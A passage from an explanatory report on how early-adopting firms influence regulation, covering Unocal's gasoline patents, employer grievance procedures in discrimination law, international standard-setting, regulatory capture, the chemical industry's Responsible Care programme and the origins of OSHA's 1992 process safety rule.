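| One firm | No | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two equal firms | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two equal firms | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist that expects the regulator to revise the standard does no research, since the regulator would respond to any success by tightening the standard. Two competitors behave differently because if one holds back, the other can innovate, bring about a tighter standard and leave the first with higher costs.

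The leader loses this advantage if rivals can copy it. When four-fifths of what one firm learns passes to the other, both stop innovating and the required cut falls to 90 percent. Patents and secrecy therefore matter a great deal to this strategy.

The regulator may also refuse to help the leader. If the rival's compliance costs are moderately higher than the leader's, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, and the leader has almost no reason to innovate further. If they are much higher, the leader innovates heavily and the regulator accepts a strict standard that drives the rival out of the market. If they are higher still, the regulator sets no standard. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the numbers he chose, so the thresholds mean little, but regulators have worried about competition in practice. When the US Department of Energy set refrigerator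 standards in 1998, it was concerned that requiring the efficiency of the best manufacturer might raise antitrust problems.

### Unocal's gasoline and DuPont's refrigerants

Puller's best example is the oil company Unocal. In the late 1980s it began researching less-polluting gasoline, and in December 1990 it applied for the first of five patents. California's air regulator was then drafting a standard for cleaner summer gasoline and relied on the refiners to show which blends were cost-effective. In June 1991 Unocal gave the regulator results indicating that certain changes to gasoline would reduce emissions fairly cheaply. The standard California adopted that November overlapped with critical parts of Unocal's patent application. In 1992 Unocal amended the application to resemble the standard more closely.

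Unocal had not mentioned the patents during the rulemaking. It announced them in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, which left other refiners little time to work around them. The courts allowed it to collect 5.75 cents on each gallon that infringed. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint alleging that Unocal had hidden its plans in order to get its specifications into the rule. Unocal gave up enforcing the patents in 2005, in a settlement reached as Chevron was buying the company. The specifications stayed in the rule, but the firm lost the income it had expected from them.

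DuPont's motives are harder to establish. It had long been a very large producer of CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, but smaller manufacturers were entering the market and pushing prices down. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes, while the smaller firms lagged far behind. It supported the limits in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, and later announced that it would begin its own phase-out a year early. Some analysts believe it wanted a worldwide ban to move customers into a market with fewer competitors. The head of the UN's environment programme said the negotiations had been hard because each side wanted an edge over the other. This evidence fits the theory, but it would also fit a company that had accepted the science, expected a ban and wanted to have something to sell afterwards.

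The record is a little clearer for Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules, as the theory predicts. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool believed regulation could be "used to their competitive advantage", though that is a rival's opinion.

### How an employer's procedure became a legal defence

In the economic models, a regulator sets a definite standard, but many laws don't contain one. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment but gives little detail about what an employer must do to avoid it. Employers had to work out for themselves how to comply, and over time judges accepted some of their answers. The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it governs.

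Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, traced the process through grievance procedures, which let employees complain of discrimination internally. Personnel specialists recommended them as protection against lawsuits, and employers adopted them, partly to show that they took the law seriously. The procedures resembled small courts, with complaints, hearings and appeals, which made it easy for judges to see them as fair. Employers' lawyers then began to cite them in court. Judges at first only mentioned the procedures, but later treated them as relevant to whether the employer had broken the law.

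In 1986, in a case about sexual harassment at a bank, the Supreme Court held that simply having a grievance procedure did not protect an employer. The bank's procedure required an employee to complain first to her supervisor, who in this case was the man she accused. In two decisions in 1998, the Court allowed an employer to escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct such behaviour, and if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the channels it provided. This defence was not available when the harassment had led to something like dismissal or demotion. In practice, a complaints procedure became the usual way to show reasonable care.

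It is easier to show that employers adopted the procedures before the Court accepted them than to show that employers' adoption led the Court to accept them. The federal agency that enforces the Act had encouraged employers to take preventive steps, so the Court did not get the idea from employers alone. Judges may also have accepted the procedures because they thought them useful.

A later study, *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), provides better evidence. It examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something that could not be observed directly. An employer's procedure should therefore carry less weight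 when the other side has the resources to challenge it, or when a court can check the result for itself.

Edelman's main worry, developed in *Working Law* (2016), is that such structures may do little to reduce discrimination. A firm that expects a court or agency to judge it by its procedures has less reason to check whether they work. The same problem arises with any management-based rule, because an inspector can assess a written plan much more easily than the safety it is meant to produce.

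Unlike in the other routes, the statute already exists when the firm acts, but its practical meaning is unsettled. If enough employers copy one another, judges come to see the common practice as what a reasonable employer does, so the early adopter also doesn't need to persuade a regulator or even intend to influence the law.

### Reaching the standards committee early

Private committees write much of the technical detail that later enters public rules. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli asked who gets their way in these committees when members disagree. They studied three international bodies. The International Accounting Standards Board writes company accounting rules that more than a hundred countries use. The other two, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce 85 percent of the international standards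 for manufactured goods.

*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises its authors' argument. Governments delegate technical rules to a private body, partly because their own regulators lack the expertise and resources to write them. In many fields a single body has no serious competitor, so its standard becomes the global one. To influence that standard, a country's firms need to learn early what the body plans to work on and present a common position while it drafts the standard. A country's economic power matters much less than how well its standards organisations pass on information and settle domestic differences.

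Büthe and Mattli found that American interests tend to prevail in financial reporting and European interests in product standards. They attribute this to how standard-setting is organised at home. In the United States, one private board writes accounting standards, but many separate, often competing bodies write product standards. European countries typically have one national body for product standards, which can collect its industry's views and take a single position abroad. Economic power does not easily explain the difference, because the American economy is the same in both cases.

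An early adopter has an advantage in such a system because it can bring a working practice to the first meeting. According to *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, a chapter of the same book, ISO and IEC procedures reward early involvement that nobody contests. Once a draft exists, everyone else has to argue for changes to it. But if firms from the same country bring rival practices, they may lose to a group that settled its differences beforehand. Early arrival also achieves little if several bodies compete to write the standard, or if governments decline to use the one that wins.

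The evidence comes from surveys of more than two thousand firms and from over two hundred interviews, because the private bodies keep few records. Firms probably know whether they heard about a proposal in time, but they may be less reliable about why they won or lost, and those that lost have some reason to blame the procedure.

### Capture or useful expertise?

All four theories describe private firms influencing public rules, which many critics regard as regulatory capture. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) recalls a report in which associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader described the US Food and Drug Administration as a puppet of industry. They argued that when the law gives officials discretion, industry benefits and consumers do not. They also criticised the agency for presuming that almost all manufacturers could be trusted to put the public interest before profit. Early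 adopters benefit from this discretion because officials can use their existing practices to fill gaps in the statute.

The opposing view is that a poorly informed agency needs what early adopters know. A firm that has used a practice for several years can say what it costs, where it fails and whether it works outside a laboratory. Without that knowledge, officials may write a rule that nobody can follow, or an easy one that achieves nothing. California's regulator had good reason to ask refiners about gasoline because they had done the research.

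Both views can fit the same events. A regulator that copies an early adopter's practice may have been captured, or it may have chosen the best option available. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a demanding standard of proof. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards that of the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action (quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, The New Rambler). Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, specifically enough that evidence could contradict the claim. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest to the industry's benefit, and that the industry intended this and did something capable of causing it.

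The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Statutes are a firmer basis than a researcher's own opinion, but they help least where they are vague, which is where early adopters have the most influence. Engstrom (2013) adds that any claim of capture depends on what policy would have looked like if the industry had not interfered, which is hard to know.

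Capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when the regulation does the public more harm than good, and weak when the regulation is still useful but less than it could have been. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer.

By this definition, the case against Unocal is fairly good but limited. Unocal acted, and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that company officials had discussed internally how to get a gasoline standard that overlapped with its patents. If so, Unocal also had intent. The harm to the public interest is less clear. California wanted cleaner gasoline at a reasonable cost, and the standard provided cleaner gasoline, but motorists may have paid more than they needed to, since the regulator might have chosen a different blend had it known about the royalty. That would be weak capture in a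 single episode, whereas the definition requires something consistent or repeated.

A looser test would be to presume capture whenever an agency regularly adopts what firms propose. Researchers could apply it without knowing what officials and companies said in private, but they would also count every good idea that came from industry as capture, and so could not distinguish the two sides of the dispute. Under the stricter test, much real capture will go unproved because intent is usually hidden, so a failure to prove capture should not count as evidence that the agency acted well.

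The disagreement is largely about whether the agency had any other way to learn what it needed to know. If it could test the practice itself, or hear from competitors who had tried something different, it had less need to rely on one firm's account. It also matters whether the firm disclosed what it stood to gain. Carmakers, other refiners, and consumer and environmental groups all took part in California's gasoline rulemaking, but this didn't protect anyone because none of them knew about the patents.

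### When a working practice invites a stricter rule

An early adopter may convince the regulator that a practice works, and the regulator may then want more of it. Officials often hold back from a strict rule because they fear that it is impossible or too expensive. A firm that voluntarily meets the standard removes that reason for holding back. This is the ratchet effect in Puller's model, and it can hurt the firm that moved first if the final rule goes well beyond what the firm has already built. This happened to US carmakers with automatic emergency braking, where the eventual rule required more than they had pledged.

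The risk gives firms a reason to hide what they can do, or to avoid finding out. Analysts have claimed that carmakers delayed emission standards for several years in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their work on the technology. California adopted requirements for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, then relaxed the schedule several times because few suitable vehicles were commercially feasible. Slow progress gave carmakers more time in that case, though it is difficult to tell whether a firm is unwilling or unable to develop a technology.

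Holding back works only if competitors do the same. Coordination could help the public in the forestalling model, but in Puller's model it could harm them, because firms that do all their research together can agree to discover very little. In October 1989, the major carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint research project on cleaner gasoline. Unocal was a member but also continued its own research, and it took the results of that separate work to California's regulator in 1991.

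## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is a voluntary programme that chemical trade associations run for their members. It began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), the programme's Canadian founders wanted to regain public trust and to forestall or influence regulation. Researchers have since measured whether members behaved better than other firms. Several major chemical laws passed after the industry had begun to act.

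### From Canada to the United States

In the early 1980s the chemical company Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the chemical industry. A company could therefore run its plants well and still suffer for an accident at another company's plant.

In 1979, the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions. When it asked chief executives to sign the statement, several hesitated, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as a standard after an accident. In 1984, a poll showed that the public widely distrusted the industry, and that December a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. These events overcame the resistance, and the association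 made the commitment a condition of membership. Company leaders also wanted to avoid regulation like that growing in the United States, and the Canadian federal government was already reviewing its law on toxic substances.

In March 1985 the US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), started a programme narrower than Responsible Care. Called Community Awareness and Emergency Response, it encouraged plants to talk to their neighbours and plan for emergencies. That August a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 130 people to hospital. The industry's reputation was already falling. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 percent to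 58 percent. The association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

### What members had to do

The US version had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health, and product stewardship (a firm's responsibility for its products after they leave the plant). Like management-based rules, the codes let companies decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

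Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. At first there was no deadline, and only a hired consultant saw individual companies' results, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. Nobody outside the industry had to check them. The association said it would revoke the membership of any company that persistently broke the codes, but one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled no one by the time King and Lenox wrote.

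The association had reasons to be gentle with its members. It depended on their dues, and antitrust rules often restrict how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. But it applied more pressure over time. In 1996 its board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for putting every practice in place, and began giving the names of slow companies to a board committee. Some firms reportedly resigned from the association rather than do more.

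Canada's version was stricter. Companies had three years to carry out all 152 elements of the Canadian codes. From 1994, a team of industry experts, a member of the programme's outside advisory panel and someone from the local community checked each company's work. The association asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach. The main statistical studies cover the United States, so their results may not apply to Canada.

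### Did members pollute less?

Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of the fall to government reporting requirements, a government-sponsored voluntary programme and legal limits. In the United States, emissions from the whole chemical industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Neither figure isolates the effect of Responsible Care, because other firms were also polluting less.

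Comparisons of members with non-members can be skewed by self-selection, because firms that choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their pollution. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms with hard-to-fix pollution problems join for the good publicity, and more effective than it is if the firms that join were going to clean up anyway.

King and Lenox used the public inventory of toxic releases to compare 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions departed from that level. Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same business.

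They then compared improvement in two ways. The first adjusted for recorded differences between firms, such as size and initial pollution, and showed that members improved more slowly than non-members. The second, a fixed-effects model, also adjusted for unrecorded differences that stayed the same over time, and showed no statistically significant difference in improvement. But its estimate of the programme's effect relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect.

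King and Lenox also found that non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at roughly the same pace. They suggest the programme may have led outsiders to put more pressure on firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect on the industry as a whole.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger handled self-selection with instrumental variables in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. This requires a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For firms with several plants, they used the characteristics of the firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. For the full sample,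 they used facts such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

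That figure is uncertain. An earlier working paper used 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from the same years. Its main estimates were close to zero and not statistically significant, and only some variants showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. The method also assumes that firms don't apply what they learn about cutting pollution at one plant to their other plants, which many surely do. The evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce pollution much. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion to the latter by different methods, and the largest reduction in the working paper's main range of estimates was only 2 percent.

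The codes covered more than toxic emissions. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized member firms in which some managers said the programme had changed little and others called it a new way of thinking. But virtually all the firms had involved more employees in community relations, and all had begun to audit the safety of the companies that carried their chemicals. Chemical distributors responded by creating their own code in 1991. They later made outside audits compulsory, and their association ended the membership of nine companies that refused an on-site audit. Distributors had more reason to comply because a manufacturer could take its business elsewhere.

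### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. This time their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to reduce these pollutants, so a firm with a high share gave up less by joining. The share should also have little to do with accidents.

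One study estimates that Responsible Care membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. The estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants when the study instead matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, it is significant only at the 10 percent level. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants each year, almost four times the rate of 1.12 at non-member plants. Members may well have run more dangerous plants, but that is a very large gap. The study also estimates that, among the types of accident most closely related to its codes, the programme prevented 5.75 per 100 plants. Those accidents are a subset of the total, so the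 programme cannot have prevented more of them than it prevented overall. The matched estimate is more plausible, although matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

The programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Safer plants save a company money on liability and insurance, and managers can prevent accidents by paying closer attention, without much new equipment. Cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive changes to the production process, and some of the pollutants had no legal limit. A voluntary programme may work best where firms already stand to gain and mainly need a reminder.

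### Certification by outside auditors

In the 1990s the US association introduced an optional review. Managers from other chemical companies visited a firm together with outsiders, including someone from the local community. They checked whether the firm had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The firm owned the report and decided who could see it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

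In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the system began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits of headquarters and individual plants by the end of 2007. They then had to renew the certificate every three years.

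King and Lenox had argued that self-regulation might need informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties. Certification supplied some of that outside scrutiny, so it offered a test of the idea. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 member and non-member plants before and after certification began, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant change in their frequency or severity. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

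The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress. The programme did not set a level of emissions for companies to meet, so an honest auditor could certify a company that had set itself low goals.

### The laws that passed anyway

In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires local committees to plan for chemical emergencies, and companies to tell the public what hazardous substances they hold and release. The industry's own emergency programme, by then a year and a half old, had not prevented the law. One reason may be that voluntary planning looked inadequate. *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents* (Montgomery, 1986) cites a federal audit in which several state officials said they had not used a similar EPA programme because it was voluntary and came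 with no money.

The law borrowed from the EPA's own voluntary programme. The US Code's *Emergency Planning and Notification* subchapter requires the agency to publish a list of extremely hazardous substances identical to the one in its November 1985 guidance for communities. Erie County's *Tier Two Reporting SARA Title III* fact sheet also traces the law to the EPA's programme, as well as to state and local ones. About 23 states already had community right-to-know laws. The industry may have had some indirect influence, since its programme started three months before the EPA's and Ohio drew on both for its statewide strategy. But no known record shows that Congress copied the industry.

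Regulation probably also influenced Responsible Care. The first code in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* aims "to foster community right-to-know". When members ratified the programme, a federal law had carried that phrase in its name for three years. The same law created the inventory of toxic releases that researchers later used to check whether members were polluting less.

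It is harder to tell whether Responsible Care shaped the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. They led to an EPA programme that requires plants handling certain dangerous substances to assess their hazards, including the worst possible release, and to have measures to prevent and respond to accidents (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The Amendments also called for the process safety rule of 1992, which drew on other industry guidance. The EPA duties resemble the Responsible Care codes on process safety and emergencies, and members had ratified Responsible Care a year before the Amendments. But New Jersey had enacted an accident-prevention law before Responsible Care existed in the US. It made plants list their most dangerous substances and describe their equipment and processes, and the state then judged whether they had dealt with the causes of a possible accident. Congress therefore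 had a public model available, so the resemblance alone does not establish that it used the industry's.

The 2016 chemical safety reform has less in common with Responsible Care. It rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which gave the EPA a power to restrict dangerous chemicals that the agency seldom used. By 1986 the EPA had used its main power against only polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), asbestos and one group of chlorofluorocarbons. The 2016 law requires the agency to evaluate the risks of chemicals already in use and to make a finding on each new chemical before manufacture begins. Responsible Care's product stewardship code left such judgments to the companies. The American Chemistry Council supported the reform, but there is no sign that its drafters took their method from the programme.

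Vidovic and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Regulators might have copied the codes, or the companies might have anticipated what regulators would require after Bhopal. The percentages fit either explanation, but the history of the 1986 law favours the second. On this evidence, Responsible Care does not meet the test of lasting influence for any of the three US laws, because there is no record of borrowing from its codes. It did not prevent those laws either. It may have delayed the 2016 reform or kept other proposals from appearing, but nobody has shown that it did.

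### Better evidence of influence in Canada

Moffet and colleagues think the Canadian association may have influenced the form of the National Pollutant Release Inventory, through which companies report their emissions to the federal government. The association had developed its own reporting system in the early 1990s. The government's inventory was less intrusive than the American one, covering fewer substances and requiring less information about transfers within a company. If so, the association helped shape later regulation, but the evidence is mainly the timing. Association officials, who had an interest in saying so, also say Responsible Care made the government more willing to accept voluntary commitments instead of rules, for example on benzene emissions from chemical plants.

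Responsible Care could also enter Canadian law through the courts, much as employers' grievance procedures entered US discrimination law. For most environmental offences, a company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care, and judges decide what that means partly by looking at normal industry practice. A widely used code could therefore become the standard even for firms that never joined, as the companies' lawyers had feared. But the one court order that Moffet and colleagues discuss used a different standard. In 1996 an Alberta court approved a settlement that required Prospec Chemicals to obtain certification under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, even though the company had applied to join Responsible Care.

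### A safety programme or a shield?

The industry defends the programme by saying it gets companies to do things no law requires. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Responsible Care was "about going beyond regulations" and that members cared more about what their communities wanted. In Canada, large companies helped smaller ones install controls, and both industry and government officials say that trust between them improved. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US commission of inquiry recommended that oil and gas drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care, though Finger and Gamper-Rabindran observe that nobody had yet tested whether the programme reduced accidents.

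Critics say the industry used the programme to resist regulation. The Canadian association cited the programme as a reason not to regulate members, and lobbied against stronger government powers under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. In 1993 a senior EPA official complained that the US association promoted Responsible Care while attacking regulations. Membership also did not guarantee compliance with existing law. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty imposed until then under Canadian federal environmental law.

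US campaigners also tested the industry's promise of openness. A former president of the US association had said the public should not trust the industry but "track us". PIRG (1998), a network of public-interest campaign groups, telephoned 187 member plants with seven basic questions. At 39 percent of them, callers could not reach anyone who would answer. PIRG's later report, *Irresponsible Care*, counted at least 25,188 accidents at members' facilities since 1990, with no decline. The count must include many minor incidents, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found only 304 serious accidents in their whole sample. PIRG also made no comparison with non-members, so the count cannot show whether the programme helped.

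Responsible Care may have done more for the industry's reputation than for its emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident caused to other chemical companies increased after a major industry crisis and fell after Responsible Care began. But in a 1999 survey for the Canadian association, the public still rated the industry as no better than fair at minimising risks to health and the environment.

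The programme has outlasted these disputes. The American Chemistry Council still described it in 2018 as its way of protecting employees and communities, and the council still requires its members to take part. The evidence on the programme's results is much older. The data in the certification studies end in 2010, so they cannot establish how members compare with other firms in 2025 or 2026.

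## How industry guidance became the US process safety rule of 1992

Responsible Care had no clear effect on US law, but other guidance from the same industry did. In 1992 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on process safety management, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous chemicals. In the rule's long preamble, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA names the industry documents it consulted and often says whose wording it adopted.

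### Why inspectors wanted a rule about management

After the Bhopal disaster, OSHA inspected US plants that made or used methyl isocyanate, the gas that had leaked there. It found that its standards covered workers' daily exposure to chemicals and some equipment specifications, but not how to prevent a large release. Inspectors who found a dangerous process had to rely on the employer's general legal duty to keep workers safe, and they used industry standards to show what that duty required. Industry guidance therefore carried some legal weight before OSHA wrote a rule.

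The leak at Institute, West Virginia, in August 1985 prompted a broader inspection programme. *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures* (Corbett, 1990) reports that inspectors visited 40 plants and examined one process unit in each. They concluded that inspections had to cover a plant's management as well as its equipment. In their report, they warned that detailed specifications "tend to freeze technology" and might lead employers to do less for safety, and they recommended standards for the overall management of chemical production instead.

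The hazards of a chemical plant depend on its reactions, temperatures and quantities. A rule that listed the required valves and alarms would suit some plants badly, and would hold the others to the best design available when OSHA wrote it. A company that had installed everything on the list would also have little legal reason to look for dangers the list had missed. OSHA could not easily have required a safety result instead, because disasters are so rare that a badly run plant may go decades without one. OSHA and the companies called the rule "performance-oriented", but they meant only that employers could choose their methods. The rule is management-based, because it requires planning, documentation and review.

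### From a consultants' report to a proposal

In December 1988 Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, issued recommendations for managing substances that could cause a catastrophe. It quoted a report by OSHA's own inspectors when it urged the agency to adopt this approach. OSHA credits ORC with recommending management controls, but the general idea had come from the inspectors. ORC turned it into a list of steps for companies to take.

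The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body behind Responsible Care, had also written a report on process safety management for its members. The preamble lists this report among the industry's efforts, but the rule borrows more clearly from other sources. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade body, published Recommended Practice 750, a voluntary guide for refineries and similar plants. OSHA proposed its rule that July.

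Ozog and Stickles (1991) compared the API guide with OSHA's proposal in *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared*. The guide had 11 of the proposal's 12 elements, lacking only the one on contractors. A refinery that applied the guide to its whole site would already have been close to full compliance. But they trace both documents to ORC's report, so the resemblance does not show that OSHA copied API.

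Many companies welcomed the proposal. The drug maker Upjohn was pleased that the rule would require all employers to run safety programmes for highly hazardous chemicals. OSHA estimated that, if companies could not pass on any of their compliance costs, profits would fall by an average of 1.1 percent at large establishments and 3.2 percent at small ones. That difference gave large firms a possible reason to support the rule, but the preamble does not show that this was their motive.

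### Explosions and an act of Congress

In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips chemical complex near Houston killed 24 people, by OSHA's count. In July 1990, the month OSHA proposed the rule, another explosion killed 17 at an Arco plant, and two people died at a BASF plant. Eight more died at an IMC plant in May 1991.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 15 November 1990 came between OSHA's proposal and its final rule. They gave OSHA one year to issue a process safety rule and listed 14 things the rule must contain. Nearly everything in the proposal has a counterpart on that list, in much the same order. The main exceptions are compliance audits and permits for "hot work", such as welding near flammable materials. Congress may have worked from OSHA's proposal or from the industry documents behind it, but OSHA does not say which in the preamble.

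The new law gave OSHA grounds to reject two changes that the White House budget office had suggested in September 1990. The office wanted to let each company use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other requirements it needed to meet. It also wanted the rule to expire after five years if accidents did not fall significantly. OSHA answered that Congress had given it no discretion to make the first change and had not provided for the second. The final rule came out about three months after the deadline and took effect in May 1992.

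### What OSHA copied, tightened and loosened

| Subject | API's guide or request | OSHA's 1990 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable liquids and gases | Covered if more than 5 tons of vapour could escape within minutes in a credible accident | Covered if 10,000 pounds (5 US tons) are on site in one location | 10,000 pounds, as proposed |
| First hazard analyses | Within 7 years | No deadline | Within 5 years, in yearly stages |
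| Refresher training | Every 3 years | Every year | At least every 3 years |
| Audits | Every 3 to 5 years | Every 3 years | Every 3 years |

OSHA applied API's five-ton figure more strictly. Under the guide, a company had to imagine a plausible accident and estimate how much vapour would escape. OSHA thought this too uncertain to enforce, so it assumed that the whole quantity could escape. OSHA relied more on governments for its list of about 140 toxic and reactive chemicals. It drew the list from nine sources, including state laws in New Jersey and Delaware, and calculated the threshold quantities much as Delaware had.

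OSHA had proposed allowing only six methods of hazard analysis, in which a team works out what could go wrong in a process. Exxon and others objected that the list would freeze technology, as the inspectors themselves had argued, and OSHA agreed to allow any other suitable method. It also clarified that companies could describe the effects of a release without modelling gas clouds or calculating probabilities. The proposal would have made companies carry out every recommendation from the team, but OSHA changed it to let them reject a recommendation if they recorded how they had resolved it.

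Marathon Oil told OSHA that it was already putting API's guide into practice and would need at least five years. API asked for seven years to do the first hazard analyses. OSHA allowed five, partly because so many companies had already started. This is a mild case of the ratchet effect in Puller's model, where a firm's progress leads the regulator to ask for more. Early adopters did benefit, because an analysis from the previous five years counted if it met the rule's requirements.

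Management of change means reviewing the safety of a modification before making it. Ozog and Stickles found that plants' existing programmes often lacked it, although API's guide included it. OSHA kept the requirement and, at the suggestion of the company Air Products, extended it to changes in operating procedures. Exxon supplied the definition of a "replacement in kind", a new part that satisfies the design specifications and is therefore exempt. API's guide provided the rule's text that lets a plant reconstruct lost technical information during its hazard analysis. ORC wrote the definition of "catastrophic release", but OSHA removed the reference to people outside the workplace because its authority does not cover them.

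The companies won part of what they wanted on mechanical integrity, the upkeep of equipment. Several asked to decide for themselves which equipment was critical, but OSHA kept its own list and added pumps, as a paper-industry association and the United Steelworkers had suggested. OSHA did loosen the proposed requirement that inspections follow applicable published codes. The final rule requires only "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which can include a company's internal standards. The proposal would also have required companies to repair deficient equipment before using it again. After several companies argued that sudden shutdowns are dangerous, OSHA let companies continue using such equipment if they took steps to keep it safe.

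OSHA conceded less on incident investigation. Companies must start investigating within 48 hours, even after a near miss, although Monsanto wanted that deadline only for actual releases. OSHA also kept the requirement to audit every three years, despite requests for every five. However, it dropped its demand for an audit team, so one knowledgeable person, who may work for the company, can do the audit.

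### Employees and contractors

The proposal had left open whether union representatives should have a guaranteed place on the teams that analyse hazards and investigate accidents. Several unions wanted this, but companies opposed it, saying that they should choose team members for their expertise.

The 1990 law required employers to consult "employees and their representatives" on hazard assessments and accident prevention. Exxon took this to mean an exchange of views before an analysis began. A Shell representative said that the company already consulted its unions and that OSHA didn't need to add any wording. OSHA nonetheless added a separate section requiring employers to write a plan for employee participation, consult workers on every part of the safety programme and give them access to the hazard analyses. The unions did not get their guaranteed place, but workers gained rights that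 the proposal had lacked. These rights came from Congress rather than from industry guidance.

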